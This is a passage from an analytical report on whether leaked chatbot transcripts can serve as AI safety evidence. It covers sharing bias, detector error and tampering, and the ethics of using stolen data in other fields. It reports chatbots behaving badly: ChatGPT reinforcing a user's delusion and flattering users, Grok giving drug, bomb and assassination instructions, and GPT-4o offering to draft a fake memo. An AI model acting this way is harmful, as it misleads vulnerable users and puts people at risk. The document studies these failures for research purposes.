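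Landymore's *Leaked Logs Show ChatGPT Coaxing Users Into Psychosis* describes a conversation of nearly five hours in which ChatGPT helped a user invent a new physics called "The Orion Equation". Asia Business Daily's *After a 5-Hour Chat with ChatGPT* adds that the user worked at a petrol station. When the user wanted to take a break because they were "going crazy thinking about this", ChatGPT assured them that they weren't crazy and that some of history's greatest ideas had come from people outside the academic system. A tester who sends single prompts would miss this failure, which lay in how the chatbot responded when someone already deep in a delusion tried to step away.

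The Post measured a milder form of agreement across all 47,000 conversations. ChatGPT began a reply with "yes", "correct" or something similar nearly 17,500 times, about ten times as often as it began with "no" or "wrong". The count alone can't establish a major sycophancy problem, because "yes" can be the right answer, as when someone asks whether they can freeze cooked rice. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Has Problems Saying No* nonetheless treats it as evidence of one. The ChatGPT conversations in ShareChat average 5.3 exchanges, and if the Post's were about as long, the 17,500 affirmative openings would amount to roughly 7 per cent of replies. Measuring sycophancy would require counting how often ChatGPT agreed when the user was wrong. The Post did find some such cases, including conversations in which ChatGPT endorsed conspiracy theories, and they are better evidence than the count.

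The quality of medical advice varied widely. A chair of medicine at the University of California San Francisco gave failing marks to four of ChatGPT's answers about health problems and full marks to four others, but the sample is far too small to estimate an error rate.

The Grok links exposed a different kind of failure. Landymore's *A Huge Number of Grok AI Chats Just Leaked* reports that *Forbes* found conversations in which Grok explained how to make fentanyl, build a bomb, write malware and carry out suicide. *Fortune* also reviewed some of the transcripts, so the findings don't depend on *Forbes* alone. Nolan reports that one contained instructions for making an illegal drug and another a detailed plan to assassinate Elon Musk. Both answers broke the terms of service of xAI, Grok's developer.

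Yan and colleagues examined whether chatbots did what users wanted. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, listed each of the user's intentions in a conversation and judged whether the chatbot had met it completely, partly or not at all. Claude fully met 88 per cent of them, ChatGPT 83 per cent and Gemini 77 per cent. Perplexity, an AI search engine, scored lowest, at 67 per cent.

Three of the researchers checked 133 intentions from 64 English conversations by hand, and Qwen's verdicts matched their agreed answers 87 per cent of the time. An error rate of about one in eight matters little for the 21-point gap between Claude and Perplexity, but it is larger than the 5-point gap between Claude and ChatGPT. About 27 checked intentions per chatbot are too few to show whether Qwen judged some chatbots more leniently than others. The conversations also come from different periods, so the gaps may partly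 reflect the age of the models. The scores don't measure truth or safety, so a complete recipe for methamphetamine would presumably count as a success.

ShareChat also shows that Grok cited posts on X 40,624 times, more than three times as often as it cited Wikipedia. Yan and colleagues suggest that this makes Grok's answers more current but potentially less stable and more biased.

### What users asked and disclosed

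Much of the press coverage concerned what people had typed, which is evidence about users but not necessarily about faults in the model. In Digital Digging's most widely repeated example, a user claimed to be a lawyer for an energy company that wanted to displace a small indigenous community in the Amazon and build a dam. He asked how to get the lowest price from people who, he wrote, didn't know what their land was worth. The question is shocking whatever ChatGPT replied, but a safety researcher would need to know whether ChatGPT helped him, and press accounts quote him at much greater length than they quote the reply.

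In another example, a researcher had ChatGPT write most of an academic paper, sent it to a professor and reported getting a grade. Digital Digging found around 100 conversations in which students had the chatbot do their work. In the third example, an Arabic speaker asked for a story attacking Egypt's president. ChatGPT wrote it, which was hardly a failure, but the exposure of the conversation endangered the user because it contained enough context to identify them. Gizmodo's *Leaked ChatGPT Conversations* mentions domestic violence victims who had worked through escape plans.

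The Post also found that about 10 per cent of the conversations appeared to involve emotions, role play or a wish for company, and that users had typed in more than 550 different email addresses and 76 phone numbers.

### Exposed servers and breached apps

In March 2025 the security company UpGuard (2025) found about 400 internet-connected servers on which people, mostly hobbyists, were running free AI models. Outsiders could read the latest prompt, if there was one, on 117 of them. Fifty of these showed a standard test question about particle physics, and 44 showed nothing. Three were running long erotic role plays. UpGuard recorded the prompts on two of the three for 24 hours and collected 952 different messages from 108 scenarios. Five scenarios sexualised fictional children aged 7 to 12.

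UpGuard could tell that the sexual content was part of the set-up because it could see the system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation and that users often can't see. Grok's bomb instructions broke its developer's rules, but the people behind these servers had apparently chosen their models and scenarios for explicit role play, so UpGuard's finding shows missing safeguards more than failed ones.

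Five scenarios out of 108 is 4.6 per cent, but the data came from two servers on a single day. According to WIRED's *Sex-Fantasy Chatbots Are Leaking a Constant Stream of Explicit Messages* (2025), UpGuard could not identify the websites or services behind the prompts, and the data contained no usernames. The 952 messages could have come from hundreds of people or only a few.

No academic study of transcripts from a breached companion app or wrapper app appears to have come out in 2026, although there were plenty of breaches. In April 2026, a breach at My Lovely AI, an "AI girlfriend" service, exposed more than 100,000 users, according to Have I Been Pwned's *My Lovely AI Data Breach*. Malwarebytes' *NSFW app leak exposes 70,000 prompts linked to individual users* counts 113,000 explicit prompts in the data, most tied to a user ID. In 2025, two other companion apps exposed 43 million messages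 from over 400,000 people, according to Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps*.

Reports like these count records, warn users about blackmail and describe what people asked for, but they rarely examine the chatbot's replies. Press coverage of the wrapper app Chat & Ask AI likewise quoted users' questions about suicide and drugs. The answers from the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models would have been far more useful for safety research.

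Academics who study companion apps have used donated transcripts instead. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 conversations donated by users of Replika and Character.AI, and kept 145 after excluding very short ones and role play unconnected to the user's real life. Donors also choose what to share, so donated transcripts still have selection bias. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) still describes the real-world evidence on chatbot harm as largely qualitative, legal or journalistic.

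### Were the failures new, and did anyone fix them?

None of the failures seems to have been new to safety researchers. OpenAI had hired a clinical psychiatrist for its safety team in March 2025, five months before the Journal's article. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London whom the Journal quoted, had co-published a paper on AI-enabled delusion the month before the article, and the Human Line Project had already collected 59 cases. Testers had long been able to get dangerous instructions out of chatbots. 404 Media's *Hacked ‘AI Girlfriend’ Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse* had described users' attempts to create sexual role play involving children on Muah.ai, a site whose database a hacker stole in 2024.

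The leaks added detailed examples from users no researcher had recruited, but people also volunteer such material. Micky Small gave CBS News hundreds of pages of logs in which ChatGPT told her she was at least 12,000 years old and had lived thousands of past lives.

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced changes in the same week as the Journal's article. OpenAI admitted that its model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and promised better detection. It also launched GPT-5, which it described as less sycophantic. Anthropic rewrote Claude's base instructions so that Claude would point out flaws in users' theories and avoid reinforcing beliefs that seemed to come from mania or psychosis.

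Despite the timing, there is only weak evidence that the leaked transcripts led to these changes. OpenAI had been working on the problem for months, and GPT-5 must have been in development well before the article appeared. Anthropic told the Journal that it regularly conducts safety research and updates its models accordingly. The reporters' questions may have hastened the announcements.

The failure became less common in later models. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that GPT-4o performed worse than GPT-5 and at one point offered to draft a fake whistleblower memo about tampering with vaccine vials. This agrees with *DelusionEval*'s results for newer models.

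The fixes that clearly resulted from the leaks, at OpenAI and the developer of Chat & Ask AI, addressed privacy and did not change how a model behaves.

### How sharing distorts the rates

Users decide which conversations to share, and their choices can badly distort the measured failure rate. Suppose a chatbot fails in 100 of 10,000 conversations, or 1 per cent. Users share 1 per cent of the ordinary conversations but 5 per cent of the failures, because failures are funny or alarming. An archive of the shared conversations would contain 99 ordinary ones and 5 failures. A researcher who judged all 104 correctly would find a failure rate of 4.8 per cent, almost five times the true rate.

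If failures embarrass users instead, the archive understates how common they are. When users share failures a fifth as often as other conversations, the same true rate of 1 per cent looks like 0.2 per cent. In general, if the true rate is *p* and users share failures *k* times as often as other conversations, the apparent rate is *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*). A larger archive doesn't correct this, because *k* stays the same, and an outsider can't calculate *k* without seeing the conversations that nobody shared.

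The Post gave a margin of error of 4.36 percentage points for its human classification. This is the standard 95 per cent margin for 500 conversations drawn at random from 47,000, calculated for a topic that makes up half of them, where the margin is widest. It covers only the difference between the 500 and the 47,000, and the difference between the 47,000 and all use of ChatGPT could be much larger. By mid-2025 users were sending about 29,000 messages a second, according to United Nations University. At five messages per conversation, the 47,000 conversations equal less than ten seconds of traffic. A random sample of that size would still be excellent, but the Post had only the conversations that users had shared and the archive had happened to copy.

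A few comparisons hint at the direction of the bias, and they don't all point the same way.

- **Emotional conversations may be over-represented.** They made up about 10 per cent of the Post's corpus. In OpenAI's study of its own traffic, personal reflection, relationships, games and role play together came to 2.3 per cent. If sharing explained the whole gap, users would have to share such conversations nearly five times as often as others. The categories differ, however, so it probably explains only part of it.
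- **Abusive conversations may be under-represented.** OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 2.9 per cent of user messages in ShareChat, compared with 6.05 per cent in WildChat, whose users had agreed in advance to publication. Yan and colleagues attribute the lower rate to people's choice of what to share.
- **Personal conversations may be under-represented too.** Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Confessions*, found private data in 8 per cent of shared conversations. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which studied participants' own ChatGPT conversations, the figure was 35 per cent, though on a different definition.

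Since the bias seems to vary by subject, no single correction would repair a whole collection.

Some shared conversations were also never sincere. Landymore thinks that at least some of the extreme Grok chats came from people testing the chatbot's limits. The same doubt applies to the supposed lawyer in the Amazon in Landymore's *Leaked ChatGPT Conversation Shows User Identified as Lawyer*. Marketers have published Grok conversations to push businesses up Google's rankings, so part of that collection is advertising. Grok has still failed if it explains to a tester how to build a bomb, but the transcript doesn't show how often someone who meant to build one would get the same answer.

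### Rare failures and imperfect detectors

Large collections are useful for finding rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations, and users are as likely to share those conversations as any others, it should appear about 10 times in 100,000 shared conversations. In a sample of 500, the number that people classified for the Post, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Finding no failures in 500 conversations is weak reassurance, since a failure rate as high as 0.6 per cent would still give that result about 5 per cent of the time.

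Researchers cannot closely read 100,000 conversations, so they use a detector, usually another AI model, to flag suspicious ones. Suppose 100 of the conversations, or 0.1 per cent, contain a particular failure. A detector that catches 90 per cent of real cases will find 90. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 99,900, it will add 999 false alarms. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, about 8 per cent, will be correct. A researcher who reported the share of flagged conversations as the failure rate would give a figure about 11 times too high.

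In principle the team can subtract the false alarms, but only if it knows their rate very precisely. If it assumed a false-alarm rate of 0.9 per cent when the real rate was 1 per cent, its corrected estimate would be 0.21 per cent, about double the true value. If it assumed 1.1 per cent, the estimate would fall below zero.

Which of the five chatbots in ShareChat appears most toxic depends on the detector. A program called Detoxify flagged 6.4 per cent of Claude's replies, the highest share for any chatbot. OpenAI's filter flagged only 3.1 per cent of Claude's replies, and its highest share was 6.3 per cent, for Grok.

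The same imperfect detector is a good search tool. A team that reads 1,089 flagged conversations to find 90 real failures avoids almost 99 per cent of the reading. The Journal similarly used length to decide which transcripts to read, but its "dozens" of delusional conversations don't give an overall rate. Dividing them by 96,000 gives too low a figure, because reporters read only a little over 100. Dividing them by the number read gives a rate for only the longest conversations.

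For the same reason, those transcripts can't establish that longer conversations are more dangerous. They are all unusually long, so there are no short ones to compare them with. Online Journalism Awards' *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions* credits the Journal's wider project with revealing that the risk grew the longer people talked. That may well be right, and *DelusionEval* found such an effect for self-harm by varying the length of the conversation history.

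### Missing context and altered records

A transcript may not show why the chatbot behaved as it did. Yan and colleagues could recover the model version for ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, but not for Claude or Perplexity. Shared pages also leave out the system prompt. Anthropic rewrote Claude's base instructions in August 2025, which could have changed the chatbot's behaviour without any change to the underlying model. Shared conversations from before and after that date might differ for this reason, and the pages would not show why.

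Shared transcripts can also leave out details that ChatGPT's memory feature carried over from a user's earlier conversations. A reader who sees only the shared conversation can't tell whether ChatGPT introduced a strange idea or drew it from a conversation weeks earlier. Etienne Brisson, who founded the Human Line Project, told the Journal that the memory feature was especially damaging to people with delusions.

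Transcripts also usually don't show what happened after the conversation. The Journal could report only that users "appeared to believe" what ChatGPT told them. Nobody knows whether the people who received the four failing health answers followed them, ignored them or saw a doctor. The transcripts are evidence that a chatbot behaved dangerously, but proving that it harmed the user requires separate evidence, such as an interview or medical records.

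Someone may also have altered the record. This is unlikely with an archived shared link, because the Internet Archive copied the page from the operator's own website and has no stake in its contents. An exposed or stolen database is easier to tamper with. ITPro's *Enterprises beware, your LLM servers could be exposing sensitive data* describes exposed servers where outsiders could read, change or delete data, including one that held patient information for a medical chatbot. A thief or reseller could also add invented conversations to a stolen file, using a language model to write convincing ones in minutes. There appears to be no proven case of an altered chat collection, but few people have had a reason to look for one.

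Leaked data is best at showing that a failure can happen, and these are the findings that forgery threatens most. Ten invented conversations would barely change a percentage calculated from 100,000, but a single one could make it look as if a model had failed in a shocking new way. A researcher who finds a striking case in a database should therefore look for similar ones from unrelated users, check that the timestamps fit the model's release date, and try to reproduce the behaviour if the model is still available. Failing to reproduce it proves little, because the behaviour may have depended on a system prompt or memory that the researcher can't see.

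### Is a full database better evidence than shared links?

| | Shared links | Full exposed database |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conversations | People who pressed "share", often on several services | Everyone who used one service |
| Which conversations | Those a user wanted to show someone, plus tests and advertising | All that the operator stored, including ones the user would have hidden |
| Context | Usually one conversation, sometimes with the model version | Often the complete history, with times, model and settings |
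| Total to calculate rates from | Unknown, because nobody can count the unshared conversations | Countable, if the researcher has the whole store |
| Risk of alteration | Low where an independent archive made the copy | Depends on everyone who had access before the researcher |

A full database removes the bias that comes from users choosing which conversations to share. Researchers could also use complete histories, like those at Chat & Ask AI, to look for failures that build up over weeks.

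The other biases remain. People who choose a wrapper app or an "AI girlfriend" may differ greatly from ChatGPT's users, and the app may add instructions that change how a model behaves. Comparisons between models within one app are also less reliable than they look, because users choose the model and may use different ones for different purposes.

Even the number of messages in a leak can be uncertain. 404 Media's figures for Chat & Ask AI work out to about 12 messages per user. OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026), an AI-written summary of news coverage, gives 406 million records from more than 18 million users, or about 23 each. Records and messages may not be the same thing, and the two counts may come from different dates. Harry, the researcher who found the exposure, analysed a sample that averaged about 17 messages per user. Unless he picked those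 users at random, a failure rate calculated from the sample might not hold for the rest of the database.

Leaked transcripts can therefore support the claim that a failure occurs, if they are authentic. For example, ChatGPT drew a user back into a delusion when they tried to stop, and Grok gave instructions for making drugs. Long transcripts can also show how a failure unfolds, including what the user said beforehand and whether the chatbot ever corrected itself. Transcripts can't show how common a failure is among all users, and shared links can't reliably show which company's chatbot fails most.

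The amount of data a researcher needs depends on the question. A study of how a failure unfolds might require only a few dozen conversations, which a team could read in full and check for signs of tampering. A study of how often failures occur would need close to an app's complete database, including the private histories of thousands or millions of people, and its results would still apply only to that app's customers.

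## How have researchers in other fields used stolen data?

Security researchers were studying stolen passwords by 2010. Since then, political scientists, economists and researchers of extremism have used stolen diplomatic cables, customer records and forum messages. Some of this work improved password advice, and some drew heavy criticism. Two researchers who badly wanted a hacked dataset decided not to use it. Each of these cases only partly resembles the use of leaked transcripts.

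### Leaked password lists

In 2009 a hacker stole more than 32 million passwords from RockYou, which made apps for social networks, and later posted them online. Most earlier studies had tested only a few hundred or a few thousand real passwords. In *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies* (2010), Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues used the list to check whether official guidance could predict how strong real passwords were.

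The guidance came from NIST, the US standards agency, and measured password strength in bits. Each extra bit should double the number of guesses an attacker needs. The guidance assigned 4 bits to the first character, 2 bits to each of the next seven, and 1.5 bits to each character from the ninth to the twentieth. It added 6 bits if a rule required capitals and non-letters. A nine-character password under such a rule scored 4 + 14 + 1.5 + 6 = 25.5 bits, as if the user had picked it at random from about 47 million possibilities. On that assumption, an attacker with 46,000 guesses would have about a one in a thousand chance of success.

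But people don't pick passwords at random. When a site demands three digits, many users add "123" to a weak password, and attackers know to try that early. Weir and colleagues ran cracking software against samples of a million RockYou passwords. The share it cracked did not rise in proportion to the number of guesses, although NIST's guidance had assumed it would. NIST had admitted that it had little data on what people choose under particular rules. Surveys couldn't provide that data, because few people will tell a stranger their password, and those they make up for a study may be unrealistic.

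NIST now requires services to check each new password against a list of common or compromised passwords, which may include those from past breaches. Have I Been Pwned, a site that tells people whether a breach has exposed their details, supplies such a list to GitHub, Mozilla and thousands of other organisations. The stolen passwords therefore help protect people who were not in the original leaks.

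On some questions, a survey was almost as informative as stolen data. In *The Tangled Web of Password Reuse* (2014), Das, Bonneau and colleagues matched leaked accounts by scrambled email address and found 6,077 people with passwords from at least two websites. Of the password pairs, 43 per cent were identical. In the team's survey of 224 people, 51 per cent said they would reuse an existing password for a new email account. Unlike the survey, the leaks also let the team measure how easily an attacker could guess one password from another. When someone's passwords on two sites differed, the team's program could use one to guess the other within 100 attempts in 30 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent for standard software that didn't use the first password.

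Password researchers have also had to deal with possible tampering, which is a risk with leaked transcripts too. *On the Economics of Offline Password Cracking* (2020) warns that hackers may add or remove entries before they publish a list, and mentions a clean-up that discarded 5 million suspicious passwords from the RockYou data. Researchers have had a more trustworthy source since 2016, when Yahoo released statistics on the passwords of 70 million users. Bonneau, in *The Science of Guessing* (2012), had set out to collect large-scale password data legitimately rather than from breaches.

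Yahoo's statistics show how many people chose each of the most popular passwords, but not the passwords themselves. A program that learns how people construct passwords needs the actual text. *Universal Neural-Cracking-Machines* (2023) describes such a program and argues that leaks are the only way to do this research. Smaller studies can use volunteers instead. In *How Users Choose and Reuse Passwords*, 50 participants let researchers collect their real passwords and interview them. The interviews could explain why people reuse passwords, which a leaked list can't. Safety researchers could similarly interview people who donate their chat logs.

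Password researchers have differed on whether to unscramble leaked passwords. Websites often store a password as a hash, a scrambled version that is hard to reverse. Das and colleagues unscrambled all but 12 of the hashes in their data, whereas the 2023 project used only passwords that the leak had already exposed in readable form. A safety researcher would face the same choice if a leaked transcript contained a username that they could link to a real name using other records.

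### Attack-for-hire services and criminal forums

A booter is a service that knocks websites offline for a fee by flooding them with traffic. Hackers have broken into several booters and published their databases. *Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin* (Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues, 2017) reports that these databases can contain customers' names and email addresses, lists of targets, payment records, messages to the operators, and the operators' own chats.

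Researchers used the databases to study prices, payments, customer numbers and attacks. One team compared a booter's attack logs with the attacks detected by the team's own decoy computers, to find out how many the decoys missed. No other reliable record of the attacks existed. Another team was exempted from ethics review on the grounds that its data contained no identifying information. Thomas and colleagues point out that the data probably included email addresses, though they think the study had a clear ethical justification.

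Hackers have also stolen the databases of forums where criminals trade in goods such as credit card numbers. One group of researchers mapped the relationships between members of three such forums, using data that included private messages. None of the forum studies that Thomas and colleagues surveyed mentioned safeguards for the data, and some researchers republished datasets containing private information. The University of Wolverhampton's *Toward Ethical Research Using Datasets of Illicit Origin*, a guide for ethics reviewers based on the survey, concludes that none of these forum studies was ethical. Thomas and colleagues were less harsh; they thought the findings valuable but objected to the lack of protection.

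An exposed chatbot database contains accounts, times and messages, as does the database of a booter, a service that sells denial-of-service attacks. But a booter's customers were paying for a crime, while most chatbot users just wanted help. Booter researchers could also answer many of their questions from attack logs and payment records without reading anyone's messages, whereas a study of how a chatbot treats people has to use the messages.

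### The 2012 panel

*It's Not Stealing If You Need It* (Egelman, Bonneau and colleagues, 2012) sets out the positions of four security researchers who debated the use of stolen data at a workshop that year. Joseph Bonneau, who had used leaked passwords, wanted to adopt the customs of "white-hat" hackers, who look for security flaws to get them fixed. Under his proposal, researchers would avoid helping anyone with bad intentions, remove usernames where they could, make sure the company knew its data had been stolen, and seek outside review.

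Sonia Chiasson of Carleton University would accept stolen data only if the researchers could show that no harm to the victims was conceivable. She refused to let a benefit to society outweigh harm to a few people. David Dittrich, who sat on an ethics review board at the University of Washington, argued that private data remains private after a thief posts it online. He also feared that if researchers could skip review by calling stolen data public, people might start stealing data to supply them.

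Stuart Schechter of Microsoft Research gave the examples closest to leaked transcripts. He imagined researchers searching stolen emails for links between embarrassing traits, such as erectile dysfunction and a fondness for Barry Manilow. Even if the researchers named nobody, the people who wrote the emails might resent being studied. In another example, researchers use stolen medical records to train an algorithm that predicts a degenerative mental illness. Anyone with the records could then use the algorithm to find out which patients were likely to develop the illness. Schechter proposed that researchers ask whether the great majority of people in the data would agree to the study, and whether its benefits to society outweigh its harms.

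The medical example applies directly to chatbots. If a team used an exposed database to build and release a detector for delusions, a blackmailer with the same database could run the detector on it to find users who seem psychotic, including some whom no doctor has diagnosed. The team would have harmed those users even if it never published any of their messages. Password research carries much less of this risk, although Schechter warned that a password can identify someone, for instance if it contains a phrase the owner shares with a partner.

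### How researchers justified their work

General advice on research ethics, such as the US government's Menlo Report, did not cover all the problems that stolen data raises, so Thomas and colleagues examined what researchers had done in practice. They had a stake in the question because they had used leaked booter databases themselves. Their survey grew out of that work, according to a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post with the same title as the survey.

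They define data of illicit origin as data that someone collected by exploiting a flaw in a computer system, that its owner disclosed by accident, or that a person with access leaked without permission. This covers hacked and exposed chatbot databases. Shared links fit the definition less clearly, because the user created the page on purpose, and in Grok's case the company published the link.

The survey by Thomas and colleagues covers research using malware, passwords, leaked databases, classified documents and financial records. They started with papers they knew, searched for others and followed references. They checked whether each paper identified the people it could affect and the possible harms, and whether it addressed safeguards, fairness to different groups and the public interest. They also recorded which justifications it gave, whether it had an ethics section and whether a review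 board had approved it.

Of the 28 works that used stolen data, 24 did not mention a review board. Of the other four, boards had exempted two and approved two. Both approved projects had also surveyed people, and the boards had approved them for that reason. None of the 28 reported that a board had approved the use of the stolen data itself.

Thomas and colleagues report that 12 of the 28 works had an ethics section. The true figure appears to be ten, because two of the 12 marked in their results table only discussed whether using a dataset would be ethical. Even ten out of 28 probably overstates how common ethics sections are in the field, since the team chose papers partly because they raised ethical issues. All five password papers described safeguards, but none of the seven works on classified material did.

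Researchers also often left out the benefits of their work, even when mentioning them would have strengthened their case. Thomas and colleagues list four benefits: other scientists can repeat the analysis, the data may exist nowhere else, the findings can improve defences, and researchers can use the records to learn how people and institutions really behave. Overall, researchers were more reluctant to mention harms than benefits.

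Only four papers discussed sharing their data under controls. For example, the institution that holds the data can run other researchers' code and return only the results. That would suit transcripts, because others could check a finding without receiving anyone's conversations.

Thomas and colleagues also assessed the five justifications that researchers gave most often. Some of them work less well for transcripts.

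| Justification | Assessment by Thomas and colleagues | How well it fits leaked transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Others have already used the data | Weak, because the earlier work may have been unethical or different | Poorly, since few academics have studied the exposed databases |
| The data is already public | Not enough, because a new analysis may identify people | Best for shared links, but users may not know that strangers can find them |
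| The research adds no harm | Possible if researchers identify nobody and keep the data secure | Doubtful if strangers have to read private confessions |
| Criminals already use the data | Can succeed if the research prevents more harm than it causes | Poorly, for the reason given below |
| The research is impossible otherwise | Can be good if the benefit is large and no further harm follows | Depends on the question and on whether volunteers could supply the data |

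The argument about criminals is strong for passwords because attackers use leaked lists to decide which passwords to try, and defenders who study the same lists can block those passwords. A blackmailer might use leaked transcripts too, but a study of whether ChatGPT encourages delusions would not help stop blackmail. Researchers would have to justify such a study by its benefits to future chatbot users, most of whom are not in the leak.

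Some later password papers explained their use of leaked data more fully. *Empirical Analysis of Password Reuse and Modification across Online Service* (2017) combined 107 leaks, identified 28.8 million people with accounts on at least two sites, and reported board approval for the research. *Exploring the Impact of Password Dataset Distribution on Guessing* (2018) discussed the people affected, the possible harms and the public interest. It printed none of the leaked passwords, in case someone still used them.

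### Diplomatic cables

In 2010 Chelsea Manning leaked 700,000 US government documents, including diplomatic cables, to WikiLeaks. Scholars have since used them to study North Korea's arms sales, American policy towards South Africa and tobacco smuggling in Italy. One document recorded that the US government had blacklisted an Italian harbour because its staff were colluding with smugglers, a fact that outsiders would have struggled to discover.

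Most of these scholars did not discuss the ethics of using the documents. One claimed that the material was declassified, but Thomas and colleagues found no evidence of this. Editors at *International Studies Quarterly* were more cautious and adopted a provisional policy of refusing manuscripts based on leaked documents if using them could count as mishandling classified material. There were grounds for concern about secrecy rules. In 2015, the journalist Barton Gellman gave a talk at Purdue University that included slides from a different leak, by Edward Snowden, and US officials demanded that the recording be destroyed.

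Such a rule protects state secrets rather than the privacy of ordinary people, so it offers little guidance on chatbot users. The case for using the cables also differs from the case for using transcripts. Cables show officials acting for a government, and citizens have an interest in what their government does. The public has a comparable interest in how AI companies' products behave, but the evidence in a transcript is in the chatbot's replies to a private person. Deleting the user's messages wouldn't separate that evidence from the private material, because the replies repeat personal details and often make little sense without the questions.

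### Patreon and Ashley Madison

Patreon is a website where supporters fund artists and other creators over long periods. Poor and Davidson (2016), in *The Ethics of Using Hacked Data*, describe their plan to scrape its project pages in August 2015. They couldn't find a way to make sure they had collected every project. In October, a hacker released the whole site, about 15 gigabytes of data. The release included all the projects they wanted, along with private messages, email addresses and passwords.

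Poor and Davidson at first disagreed about using the hacked Patreon data. One thought it was now as public as a newspaper archive, and the other thought that using it would break several ethical rules. They asked members of a mailing list for internet researchers, none of whom would have used it without reservations. They decided against using it because they could not reliably separate public from private information and might read private messages while cleaning the file. Patreon's users had expected privacy and had not agreed to the research, and the research might make the hack look legitimate. Poor and Davidson also concluded that they didn't need the data, although they wanted it.

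The drawback of that last argument was that scraping could give Poor and Davidson only an incomplete sample, and they had said they could not be certain of conclusions drawn from one. A safety researcher faces a similar choice between a biased sample of shared links and a fuller exposed database. Patreon was the easier case in one respect. Its project pages had been public before the hack, so researchers could at least hope to use only those, whereas almost nothing in a chatbot's database is public to begin with.

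Researchers were less restrained with data stolen from Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs. In August 2015 hackers published its records, including names, payment histories, sexual orientations and more than 30 million email addresses. People used the data to expose the site's customers, and relationships broke down. Some customers died by suicide, and others went to prison in countries that ban homosexuality.

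In 2018 the academic blog Research Whisperer found five papers that used the data:

- Two counted the accounts registered with companies' email addresses. One compared the figures with corporate fraud, the other with the companies' financing costs.
- One identified chief executives and finance chiefs who had accounts, and compared this with misconduct at their firms.
- One grouped users by metropolitan area and looked for links with wealth and other local characteristics.
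- One compared membership with voter records to see whether party affiliation predicted use of the site.

The researchers justified using the data in different ways. The team that studied corporate fraud had a review board exemption because its data was anonymised, public and analysed only in groups. The team that identified executives relied on advice from lawyers. The team that mapped users acknowledged the suicides and promised to handle the data with great care, while the paper on financing costs did not discuss ethics. Arfer and Jones, who used the voter records, also had an exemption, apparently after a full committee considered the study and consulted a lawyer. They compared their position with that of scientists who cite Nazi medical experiments, and argued that a ban on using the data could not undo the leak.

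Research Whisperer objected that posting stolen data online does not make it open data. The blog also warned that researchers might one day pay hackers for data they wanted. The studies it listed needed different amounts of information about individuals. Mapping users by city requires only their locations, but studying chief executives requires finding out which ones had accounts. Publishing only group averages would keep readers from identifying those executives, but the researchers would still know who they were.

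Have I Been Pwned normally lets anyone enter an email address and see which breaches contain it. Troy Hunt, who runs the site, classed the Ashley Madison data as sensitive and kept it out of the public search, because suspicious spouses could otherwise have searched for their partners. A leak from an "AI girlfriend" app would call for the same precaution, because revealing that someone had an account might harm them.

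### OkCupid

In 2016 two graduate students in Denmark scraped profiles from the dating site OkCupid, without hacking it, and published data on about 70,000 people, including usernames, ages, locations and details of their sexual preferences. The project became one of the best-known cases of condemned data research. The students defended themselves by saying that the information was already public. Aarhus University distanced itself from them, and the Open Science Framework, which hosted the file, removed it after OkCupid made a copyright claim.

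*Ethical Conundrums* (Waldek, Ballsun-Stanton and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with an earlier release. In 2015, two academics published OkCupid data in a journal with the company's permission. That data also contained identifiable information, but no one challenged it until 2021, when two other researchers persuaded the academics to redact it. The company's permission had not protected its users, and six years without complaint did not mean that the data was safe.

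The OkCupid dataset is the closest precedent for collecting shared chatbot links. In both cases strangers could open the pages, but the people who wrote them may not have expected anyone to gather them into a file. ShareChat was compiled more carefully, with a review board's approval and software that removed names and phone numbers. That may not be enough if the remaining text reveals who someone is. In 2006, reporters identified a woman from supposedly anonymous searches that AOL had released.

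### Hacked far-right forums

Waldek and colleagues also describe how they won approval to study two hacked far-right sites. Iron March was a neo-fascist forum with more than 1,500 accounts. It closed in 2017, and its entire database appeared online in 2019. Gab is a lightly moderated social network, and a 2021 breach exposed more than 40 million of its posts. Some users of both sites had gone on to commit violence offline, and the team wanted to know which online behaviour precedes it.

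They based their application on six criteria from Ienca and Vayena (2021), who ask *Is it ethical to use hacked data in scientific research?* These cover the balance of risks and benefits, the uniqueness of the data, consent, traceability (a record of where the data came from), privacy, and approval by an ethics review board. Waldek and colleagues worked through them as follows:

- **Risks and benefits.** The research might help prevent violence, and it would look for patterns rather than investigate individuals.
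- **Uniqueness.** Iron March's users wrote freely because they did not expect outsiders to watch them. Gab has restricted scraping, and the hacked data also includes private posts.
- **Consent.** Asking for consent would mean identifying the users. This could distress people who had left the movement and expose the researchers to harassment.
- **Traceability.** The team recorded how it obtained the data. It got the Gab files from a group that restricts access to verified journalists and researchers.
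- **Privacy.** It promised to replace usernames before the analysis, avoid quotations, and paraphrase or redact any that it could not avoid. It would tell the police only about threats to public safety.
- **Approval.** The board at Victoria University in Melbourne waived consent and approved the project, after its chair had advised the team on the application.

Waldek and colleagues present their case as a counterpart to the Patreon case, where the researchers had another source. They report how they gained approval but not what the study found, so its benefits are still only predicted. The case also shows that reasonable ethical tests can conflict. Waldek and colleagues thought most users would refuse to take part in research that might weaken their movement. Schechter's test would rule the study out for that reason, yet they gave the expected refusal as one of their reasons for not seeking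 consent.

Only part of their argument would apply to chatbot users. Contacting millions of people would be just as impractical, and a message about a leaked conversation might upset them. But most users pose no danger to a researcher, and many would have no reason to oppose a study of AI safety, so researchers can't justify not asking for consent by saying that users would probably refuse.

### What separated accepted uses from condemned ones

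| Data | Did researchers identify individuals? | Did they republish private data? | Was there another source? | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password lists | No, but some matched accounts by email | Usually not | Partly | Widely accepted |
| Booter databases | Not in print | No | Not for the true number of attacks | Justified, according to Thomas and colleagues |
| Diplomatic cables | They studied officials' public acts | They cited leaked documents | Rarely | Divided |
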